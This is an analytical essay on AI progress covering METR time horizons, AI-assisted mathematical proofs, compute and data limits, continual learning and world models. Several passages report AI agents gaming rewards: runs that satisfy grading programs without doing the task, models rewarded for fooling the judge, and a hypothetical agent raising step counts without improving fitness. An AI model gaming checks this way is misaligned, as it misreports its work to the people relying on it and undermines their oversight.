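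METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid the problem of scale by measuring AI against human working time. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% time horizon. METR sets the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results.

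An AI agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the AI has an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task.

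A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR says that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% for every four-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

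| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR, and the figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The figure in the last row comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The update added much longer tasks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

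Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, and Astra came out in September, so progress was around the top of the range she considered likely and more than three months early.

Estimates of how long time horizons take to double have also become shorter. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used 4 to 4.5 months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. Time horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, but about tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

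### What is wrong with the METR graph?

The tasks used to test the newest models no longer measure their abilities well. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. Cotra gives a wide 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because that set contained few very long tasks. The November update added longer ones, but Faisal reports that most of its figures for how long tasks take humans are estimates rather than measurements.

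AI agents sometimes satisfy the grading program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If some cheating escapes review, the estimates of the longest time horizons are too high.

Errors in the human times affect the level of the graph more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also bias the doubling time.

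Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably made progress look too fast while models were crossing that range. Current models are well past it, and outside it Fithian found the relationship close to what METR assumes.

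The most serious doubt is whether the graph applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its human testers know as little about the background as a new hire would. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

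Part of that gap comes from comparing different things. Naam estimated these models' METR horizons from an index of many benchmarks, and employees probably give AI some tasks that are badly specified or impossible. METR also never claimed that its horizons held for everyday work. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which is harder to explain in this way. If the gap is constant, AI will be able to do long real-world tasks a fixed time later than the METR trend implies (a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each). If the gap keeps growing, we can't use the METR trend to predict when AI will be able to do those tasks. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether the gap is constant or growing, but AI has also done badly on other tests of open-ended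 work. For example, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for LLMs. In July 2025, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of difficult math problems, was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Someone could easily have concluded from the 2025 score that LLMs lacked something essential to mathematical reasoning.

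Progress is uneven even among subjects with checkable answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

In November 2026 AI also settled three famous questions whose answers, unlike those to FrontierMath problems, were not already known. The first was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis implies that a formula mathematicians use to estimate how many prime numbers are below a given number is very accurate, with an error of at most roughly the square root of that number. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found a proof while working with Claude.

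Alpöge had a substantial part in the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work, first in an easier setting and then in one where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

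After a Lean check, experts must still confirm that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers the next day, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof. Nobody yet has an explanation that a person can read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

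The other two results came from OpenAI on November 24 and concern linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity, such as the lowest cost, under linear constraints. The constraints define a many-sided shape, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that if the shape has *n* faces in *d* dimensions, a path of at most *n* − *d* edges connects any two corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. Researchers then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the number of edges needed is at most some polynomial in *n* and *d*.

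OpenAI's system proved that no polynomial in a flat-sided shape's dimension and number of sides can limit how many steps it takes to travel along its edges between any two corners. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls the result "remarkably strong" because it also rules out a polynomial limit when each step can cross a larger face. The result means that the traditional simplex method, which moves along these edges, can't always be fast. Huiberts, who works on this method, sees little practical relevance, because real software uses shortcuts that the theory leaves out, and the smallest shape in the proof apparently has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

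The third result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which means the number of arithmetic steps it needs depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Earlier efficient algorithms may need more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits.

An unnamed internal OpenAI model produced the 57-page Hirsch paper, and Lean verified the proof. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing time it used, what it asked the model to do, or how much its researchers steered the work (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). It is therefore hard to tell whether the result came from one capable model running for a day or from a very expensive search with expert help. The difference affects how soon ordinary users could get similar results.

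*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes other major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many of them on questions that Kalai had posed or studied. These results are strong evidence against the idea that LLMs can only repeat or slightly rearrange what people have written, but weaker evidence about work in general. Proofs are ideal for the present method because a program can check them with very little computation, which isn't true of most work. A system can make a million bad attempts at a proof as long as the check identifies a good one.

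### Chips, power and data

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated, for each resource, the largest training run possible by 2030 if that resource were the only limit.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- |
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Production of chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³¹ |

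On these central estimates, power would limit scaling first, but the estimates are uncertain enough that chips or data could do so sooner. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. By the simple formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the resulting model's loss would be about 37% lower than GPT-4's.

Getting enough power to one site is difficult. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that a single site could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 (a large nuclear reactor produces about 1), and a network of sites 2 to 45. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later projected, in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Most of that range is more than one site could supply, so developers would have to split the run among several sites and move very large amounts of data between them.

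Sevilla and colleagues expected chip supply to be limited most by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and by the supply of fast memory. Developers also need many of their chips to serve users, so they can't use them all for training. Longer reasoning increases that need because each answer takes more chip time.

Text may run out sooner than either. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to have trained on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The limit in the table is higher because Sevilla and colleagues also counted other kinds of data, such as images and video. But a trillion tokens of video may not teach a model as much about law or chemistry as a trillion tokens of text. Developers can also reuse the same text a few times,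 or have models write more.

RL partly avoids the shortage, because the model learns from its own attempts. But people have to build the environments it practises in, each with a task, tools and a way to grade the result. TechCrunch reported in *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Good environments may get more expensive as models improve, since a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves, and harder tasks take more expert time to write and check.

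Time also limits RL for some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that RL is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. If a decision takes a year to show results, more computing power can't provide thousands of real attempts by next month. Developers would need a simulation accurate enough to learn from, or a model that learns much more from each attempt.

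### Money

Spending on RL could grow very quickly at first because it started as a small part of the training budget. If a developer spends 1% as much on RL as on pretraining, it can increase RL a hundredfold while only doubling its total bill. Another hundredfold increase would multiply that bill by about fifty. Once RL takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget, so some of the acceleration since 2024 may be temporary.

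Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. If it grew at that rate from $1 billion in 2027, a single run would cost about $14 billion in 2030 and $80 billion in 2032. For comparison, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November 2026 IPO, the largest on record according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Sutton's bitter lesson relied on computation getting cheaper, but budgets that more than double every year must eventually be limited by the size of the economy.

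How soon that happens depends on revenue. AI Futures reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and that Anthropic's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. A company whose revenue grows faster than its training costs can keep scaling without persuading investors to fund it. But tenfold growth can't last long from a base in the tens of billions of dollars, and investors could stop lending well before companies run out of electricity.

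A limit on spending would slow progress but not necessarily stop it. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would still get the equivalent of 2.8 times as much computing power every year. However, researchers made those improvements while their supply of chips was growing, and they used many of the chips for experiments. If better methods depend on ever larger experiments, a shortage of chips would slow the research too, unless AI speeds it up enough to compensate.

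## Can language models learn from experience after training?

Once a developer releases an LLM, its weights normally stay the same until the next version. AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is one of the largest obstacles to AGI. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his business to rewrite automatic transcripts, pick clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated the tools five out of ten and found little he could do to improve them.

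Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they get better with practice. His human editors became very good by noticing many small things about his audience and his taste. An LLM does something similar within a session. If he rewrites a bad paragraph and shows the model his version, its next suggestions are better. But the model loses that understanding when the session ends. He therefore predicted that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

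Patel illustrates the problem with an imaginary saxophone lesson. Each student gets one attempt. As soon as she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next beginner reads the notes before trying to play. Patel says no notes would be good enough to teach someone the saxophone this way, yet notes are all that users can give an LLM.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also took companies' spending on training as a sign that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly. They were paying for RL environments that teach one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might ever need. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

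Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist who had to judge whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a network for this. Patel agrees that it would work for one task. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and a job includes a hundred such judgements a day, which change from one day to the next. Building a separate training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved.

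The macrophage example seems stronger to me than the argument from spending.

A company that expected its models to learn on the job by 2028 would still want to sell one that can use Excel in 2026. Teaching a common skill once is also cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, as Patel accepts for browsers and other standard tools. People get a lot of training in advance too. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that American doctors go through college, four years of medical school and then a residency that hospitals need subsidies to provide.

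### Does the learning have to be in the weights?

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, has a useful way of describing the disagreement. It splits a learner into its weights, θ, and everything that its harness keeps outside them, *s*, such as notes and saved procedures. After some experience *e*, an update rule *U* produces a new version of both:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

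In most LLM systems in use today, θ′ = θ, so anything the system learns has to go into *s*. Patel thinks *s* can't hold what a good employee learns in six months.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the context window can hold enough. Replying to Patel on his own blog, Interconnects, Lambert called this "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks LLMs seem unable to learn a job largely because nobody gives them the relevant information. He cited an estimate that everything on his blog came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window, though he had never tried putting it in one. He expected companies to connect models to people's documents and messages, and to use much more computation to search them before each answer. Lambert accepts that LLM systems won't learn as people do, but he doesn't think they need to, just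 as a Boeing 737 doesn't need to fly like a bird.

Mowshowitz objects to the saxophone lesson analogy because a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, let it build tools, and restart it from exactly the same state as many times as he likes. Patel could also save paragraphs he has rewritten and give them to the model at the start of every session.

Another weakness of the analogy is that Patel's students are beginners. An LLM already writes and programs well, so it is more like a professional saxophonist, who could use a page of notes on how a particular band likes to play. Notes should therefore work for facts, rules and many preferences. They work less well when nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the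 reason for it.

The amount of material is also a problem. Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words in a working day takes in about 5 million in a year, or nearly 7 million tokens. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* put the longest context windows of early 2026 at one to two million tokens. A window that size could hold Lambert's blog but not a year of ordinary work, so the system would have to choose what to keep.

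### Why new training can erase old knowledge

Changing the weights would avoid the limits of notes, but training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since 1989.

A shop might use a tiny model with two weights, *a* and *b*, to predict how many hours its deliveries take. The model predicts *a* for a delivery in town and *a* + *b* for one outside town. The shop first trains it on deliveries outside town, which take 10 hours, and the model ends up with *a* = 5 and *b* = 5. Later the shop starts delivering in town, which takes 2 hours, and trains the model only on those deliveries. Training lowers *a* to 2 but leaves *b* at 5, because *b* doesn't affect predictions for deliveries in town. The model now predicts 7 hours for deliveries outside town, instead of the correct 10 it predicted before.

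The model could have fit both facts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, but nothing in the second round of training pushed *b* towards 8. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new task, and does nothing to preserve performance on the old one. Mixing some of the old deliveries into the new data would have solved the problem. Freezing *a* would have protected the old prediction, but then the model could never have learned about deliveries in town. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma.

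An LLM has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to several abilities, so developers can't easily tell which ones are safe to change. Transformer reports some evidence that forgetting may be worse in larger LLMs. Human brains seem to reduce forgetting by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes more gradually.

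### Five ways to make learning last

| Method | What lasts | Main cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long context | The text of the session, until it ends or outgrows the window | More computation for every answer | The model overlooks or misuses details |
| Written notes and retrieval | Files or a database outside the model | A search before each answer | A note leaves out what matters, goes out of date or never comes up in the search |
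| Periodic retraining | Changes to weights that all users share | A training run, with old data mixed in | Forgetting, and no learning between runs |
| Small added sets of weights | An adapter for one user, company or task | A small training run for each adapter | Too little capacity for large changes in skill |
| Weight updates during use | Changes to the weights after new experiences | Frequent training, and possibly a separate model for each user | Forgetting, and learning from bad feedback |

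Developers usually add small sets of weights by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze a matrix of weights, *W*, and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain about 65,500 weights, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing recipes but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

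LoRA may be enough to address some of Patel's complaints. Mowshowitz thinks it could teach a model Patel's preferences. In a reply to Patel's first essay, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that companies just hadn't made this easy to use.

Periodic retraining becomes more like continual learning as the gaps between runs shrink. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, also replying to Patel, described a future in which developers add a training run every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has already used RL on its users' sessions to update its model as often as every five hours. But all users share each update, so a model can become a better programmer from millions of sessions without learning how one client likes her reports.

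Giving each user a separate model wastes computing power, because a chip works efficiently when it uses the same weights to answer many requests at once. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs to produce more than 2,400 sequences at a time to make good use of the hardware. Serving one person with a fully personal set of weights might therefore take over 100 times as much computing power per answer. A large company could generate enough requests to avoid this. Adapters would also avoid most of the extra computation, because users with different adapters can share the base model.

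Google has published two designs that update weights during use. Titans attaches a small memory network to a frozen core model and changes the memory's weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning gives a model fast layers, which change immediately, and slow layers, which preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model Google's researchers built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks. However, its versions had only 0.76 to 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

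Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from experience, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and store what it learns without overwriting older memories. People still collect the data and define the problem for today's models.

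Companies also have safety reasons to keep weights fixed. If every conversation changed a model, malicious users could teach it to behave badly, and the developer's pre-release tests might no longer apply.

### How well do context and notes work?

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much LLM systems improve over a series of related problems. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has obscure table names and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. For each question, the system can run up to 15 exploratory queries, and it scores higher for using fewer. A system that remembers how the database works should therefore need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and change the format of some columns, so some of what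 the system has learned is no longer true.

A high score could come from ability rather than learning, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with and without its earlier experience. They calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, if experience raises a system's score from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. These are some of their results, averaged over six kinds of task.

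| Method | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain long context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain long context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

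Asawa and colleagues' results suggest that elaborate memory systems add little. They draw the stronger conclusion that simply keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did in most of their comparisons, but Mem0 did as well as plain context with the same model. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They learned quickly in sales forecasting but hardly at all from a series of medical studies, where misleading correlations seem to have interfered.

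These results partly support Lambert, because the best method simply added more context. But even that method achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. That gain is measured against the best obtainable score, which a skilled person might not reach either, so we can't infer from this how far the systems are from human learning. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates weights.

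*Continual Learning Exam* tests models on longer and more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one, an engineer's assistant lists the fixes a chip design needs, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, get security approval and write a notice for customers. The models' weights stay frozen, but their harnesses can carry notes and skills from one assignment to the next.

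With one chance to revise each assignment after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. Across all systems, the feedback and second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

These scores reflect competence as well as learning. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and a system must meet all of them to pass. A system with a 97% chance of meeting each one independently would pass only about 44% of the time (0.97²⁷). A system that fails the first assignment also fails the other four without attempting them. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark is better evidence of a learning problem because it compares performance with and without experience, though the models it used are now several versions old.

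### A model that rewrote its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, read and change its own weights in a programming session. They also gave the model its graded answers to practice maths problems. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to test an edit or look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. Fan and colleagues blocked the usual training tools, so every change had to come from code that the model wrote.

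The model's main fault was that many of its answers never ended. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times, until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. In an early session, it compared its hidden states on 20 answers that had finished with those on 20 that hadn't. It found the direction *u* that separated the two averages, and slightly weakened that direction in two matrices of an early layer:

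W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard that tested each proposed edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions with this safeguard, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best edit, from the eighth session, raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. It added 0.5 to one bias term in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens.

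Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains didn't build on each other. If the three submitted edits were independent, there would be a one in six chance of their accuracies coming out in rising order.

Size made a large difference. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion versions made themselves worse. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Models larger than 27 billion parameters may therefore be better at editing themselves, though Fan and colleagues tested only one family of models.

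Learning a job is a different problem. A new video editor has to learn facts and tastes she didn't have before, usually without thousands of graded practice problems, and still remember in June what she learned in January. The Qwen model mostly learned to stop generating text, which allowed it to use mathematical ability it already had. The unseen problems used to test it also came from the same collection as its practice problems. The experiment is good evidence that a model can find and fix a fault in its own weights, but very little evidence about whether it can accumulate experience.

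### Did 2026 bring a solution?

Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Less than four weeks of the year remain, and no public system learns a job the way a person does. In November, Fan and colleagues still described LLMs as models that developers train once and freeze. If "satisfying" means lasting improvement comparable to an employee's, the prediction has almost certainly failed, unless a company has an undisclosed solution.

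A more modest prediction has done better. *When Memories Get Good* argued that written memories and long contexts would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that agents such as Codex and Claude Cowork now choose some of what they keep and reuse. Lambert also expected only better context management in 2026, followed by something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027, so it is too early to judge his full prediction. Douglas never said what would count as satisfying, and he could reasonably argue that these improvements partly bear out his prediction.

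In August 2026 Patel repeated the saxophone analogy and wrote that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they have to rely on text files from session to session. He still expected continual learning to come, but gave no new date. In June 2025 he had put even odds on AI learning any white-collar job as well and as quickly as a person by 2032. That December he expected companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but thought the human-level kind might take another 5 to 10 years.

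He expects progress to be gradual, as it has been for learning from examples in the context window since GPT-3 made that ability famous in 2020. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks a single trick could instead remove the limitation, as happened when RL taught models to reason. Either route would involve an advance beyond scaling, unless Lambert is right that more context and computation are enough.

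### Sample efficiency

Learning on the job also requires learning from very few examples. A lab assistant may see only 20 slides before a colleague expects her to recognise a macrophage. LLMs need far more data than people do, at least in pretraining. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words over 20 years. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on several thousand times as much text.

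The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLMs, because people also learn from sight, touch and action, and evolution has shaped their brains. An LLM also learns about far more subjects than any person. Even so, a company that has only 20 examples of a task needs a model that can learn from those 20.

Within a session, LLMs can learn from little data. Patel's model improved after seeing one rewritten paragraph, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes LLMs as having two excellent memories, their weights and their context, with no pathway between them. On this view, models already learn quickly but lack a way to move what they learn into their weights. The essay argues that recent research has brought such a method closer than people commonly assume.

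Greenblatt thinks RL could eventually provide that pathway. He suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles an RL update. AI is worse at this because it learns less from each update and judges its own success less reliably, especially when training rewards it for fooling the judge. He regards both as differences of degree, and both are improving. Patel had considered a model that builds its own practice problems from a user's feedback, but doubted this would work for many kinds of task.

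Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes around 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as efficiently as the best people with a similar amount of computation, existing hardware would be enough for vastly superhuman systems. But he thinks AI can perform very well without learning that efficiently, by generating practice tasks, using more computation when feedback is scarce, and copying what one model learns to all the others. Those methods would help most with skills that many customers need, and least with learning the habits of a single lab.

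### Learning from an agent's own experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want AI systems to learn mainly from experience. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data is running out and can't contain discoveries that people haven't made. They propose agents that learn over long periods from the effects of their own actions. The rewards would come from the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. For example, an agent helping someone get fitter could learn from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

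Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns is an approximation it has to keep correcting. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" for this reason. Sutton also says LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

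One reply is that LLM developers have already adopted part of Silver and Sutton's proposal through RL, and that the AI proofs of 2026 went beyond anything in human text. But people still build most of the RL environments, and the learning usually stops when the model is released. An agent could also start as an LLM and learn from experience afterwards, in which case the proposal would add to LLMs rather than replace them.

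Real experience is also slow and hard to interpret. A fitness plan may take months to show results, and a person's heart rate depends on many things besides the plan. Reward hacking is also a risk, since an agent might raise the step count without improving fitness. Practice in simulators is faster, but if the big world hypothesis is right, simulators always leave out something important.

Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units. He and his colleagues developed it mainly for a related problem, in which networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Keeping a network able to learn doesn't by itself protect what it already knows, and the tests they published in 2024 used networks far smaller than today's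 LLMs, so his claim needs a demonstration at much larger scale.

If such methods work, AI could learn from experience in a way that people can't, by combining what many copies learn in different jobs. In June 2025, Patel thought this might turn a system into a superintelligence quite quickly, even without further improvements to its algorithms. By December he expected diminishing returns. He wrote that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't.

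## Does general intelligence need a model of the physical world?

Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, thinks LLMs are useful but will never lead to human-level intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world. After 12 years running AI research at Meta, he left to found AMI Labs, which works on world models instead of bigger chatbots (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

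In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that nobody has built a robot that can do tasks without training, or a car that can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports that he thinks LLMs do well at code and mathematics because those subjects consist of predictable sequences, while most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict.

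The driving example leaves out the 16 or so years the teenager has already spent seeing and moving. LeCun would say this supports his point, because those years taught her how objects behave, so she only has to learn about cars. He thinks that text can't teach an AI the same things, and that the way developers train LLMs wouldn't work well on video either.

### How much data does a child get from vision?

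LeCun supports his claim about text with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. Almost all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion. At three bytes per token, the whole stock takes up 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second to the brain:

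16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

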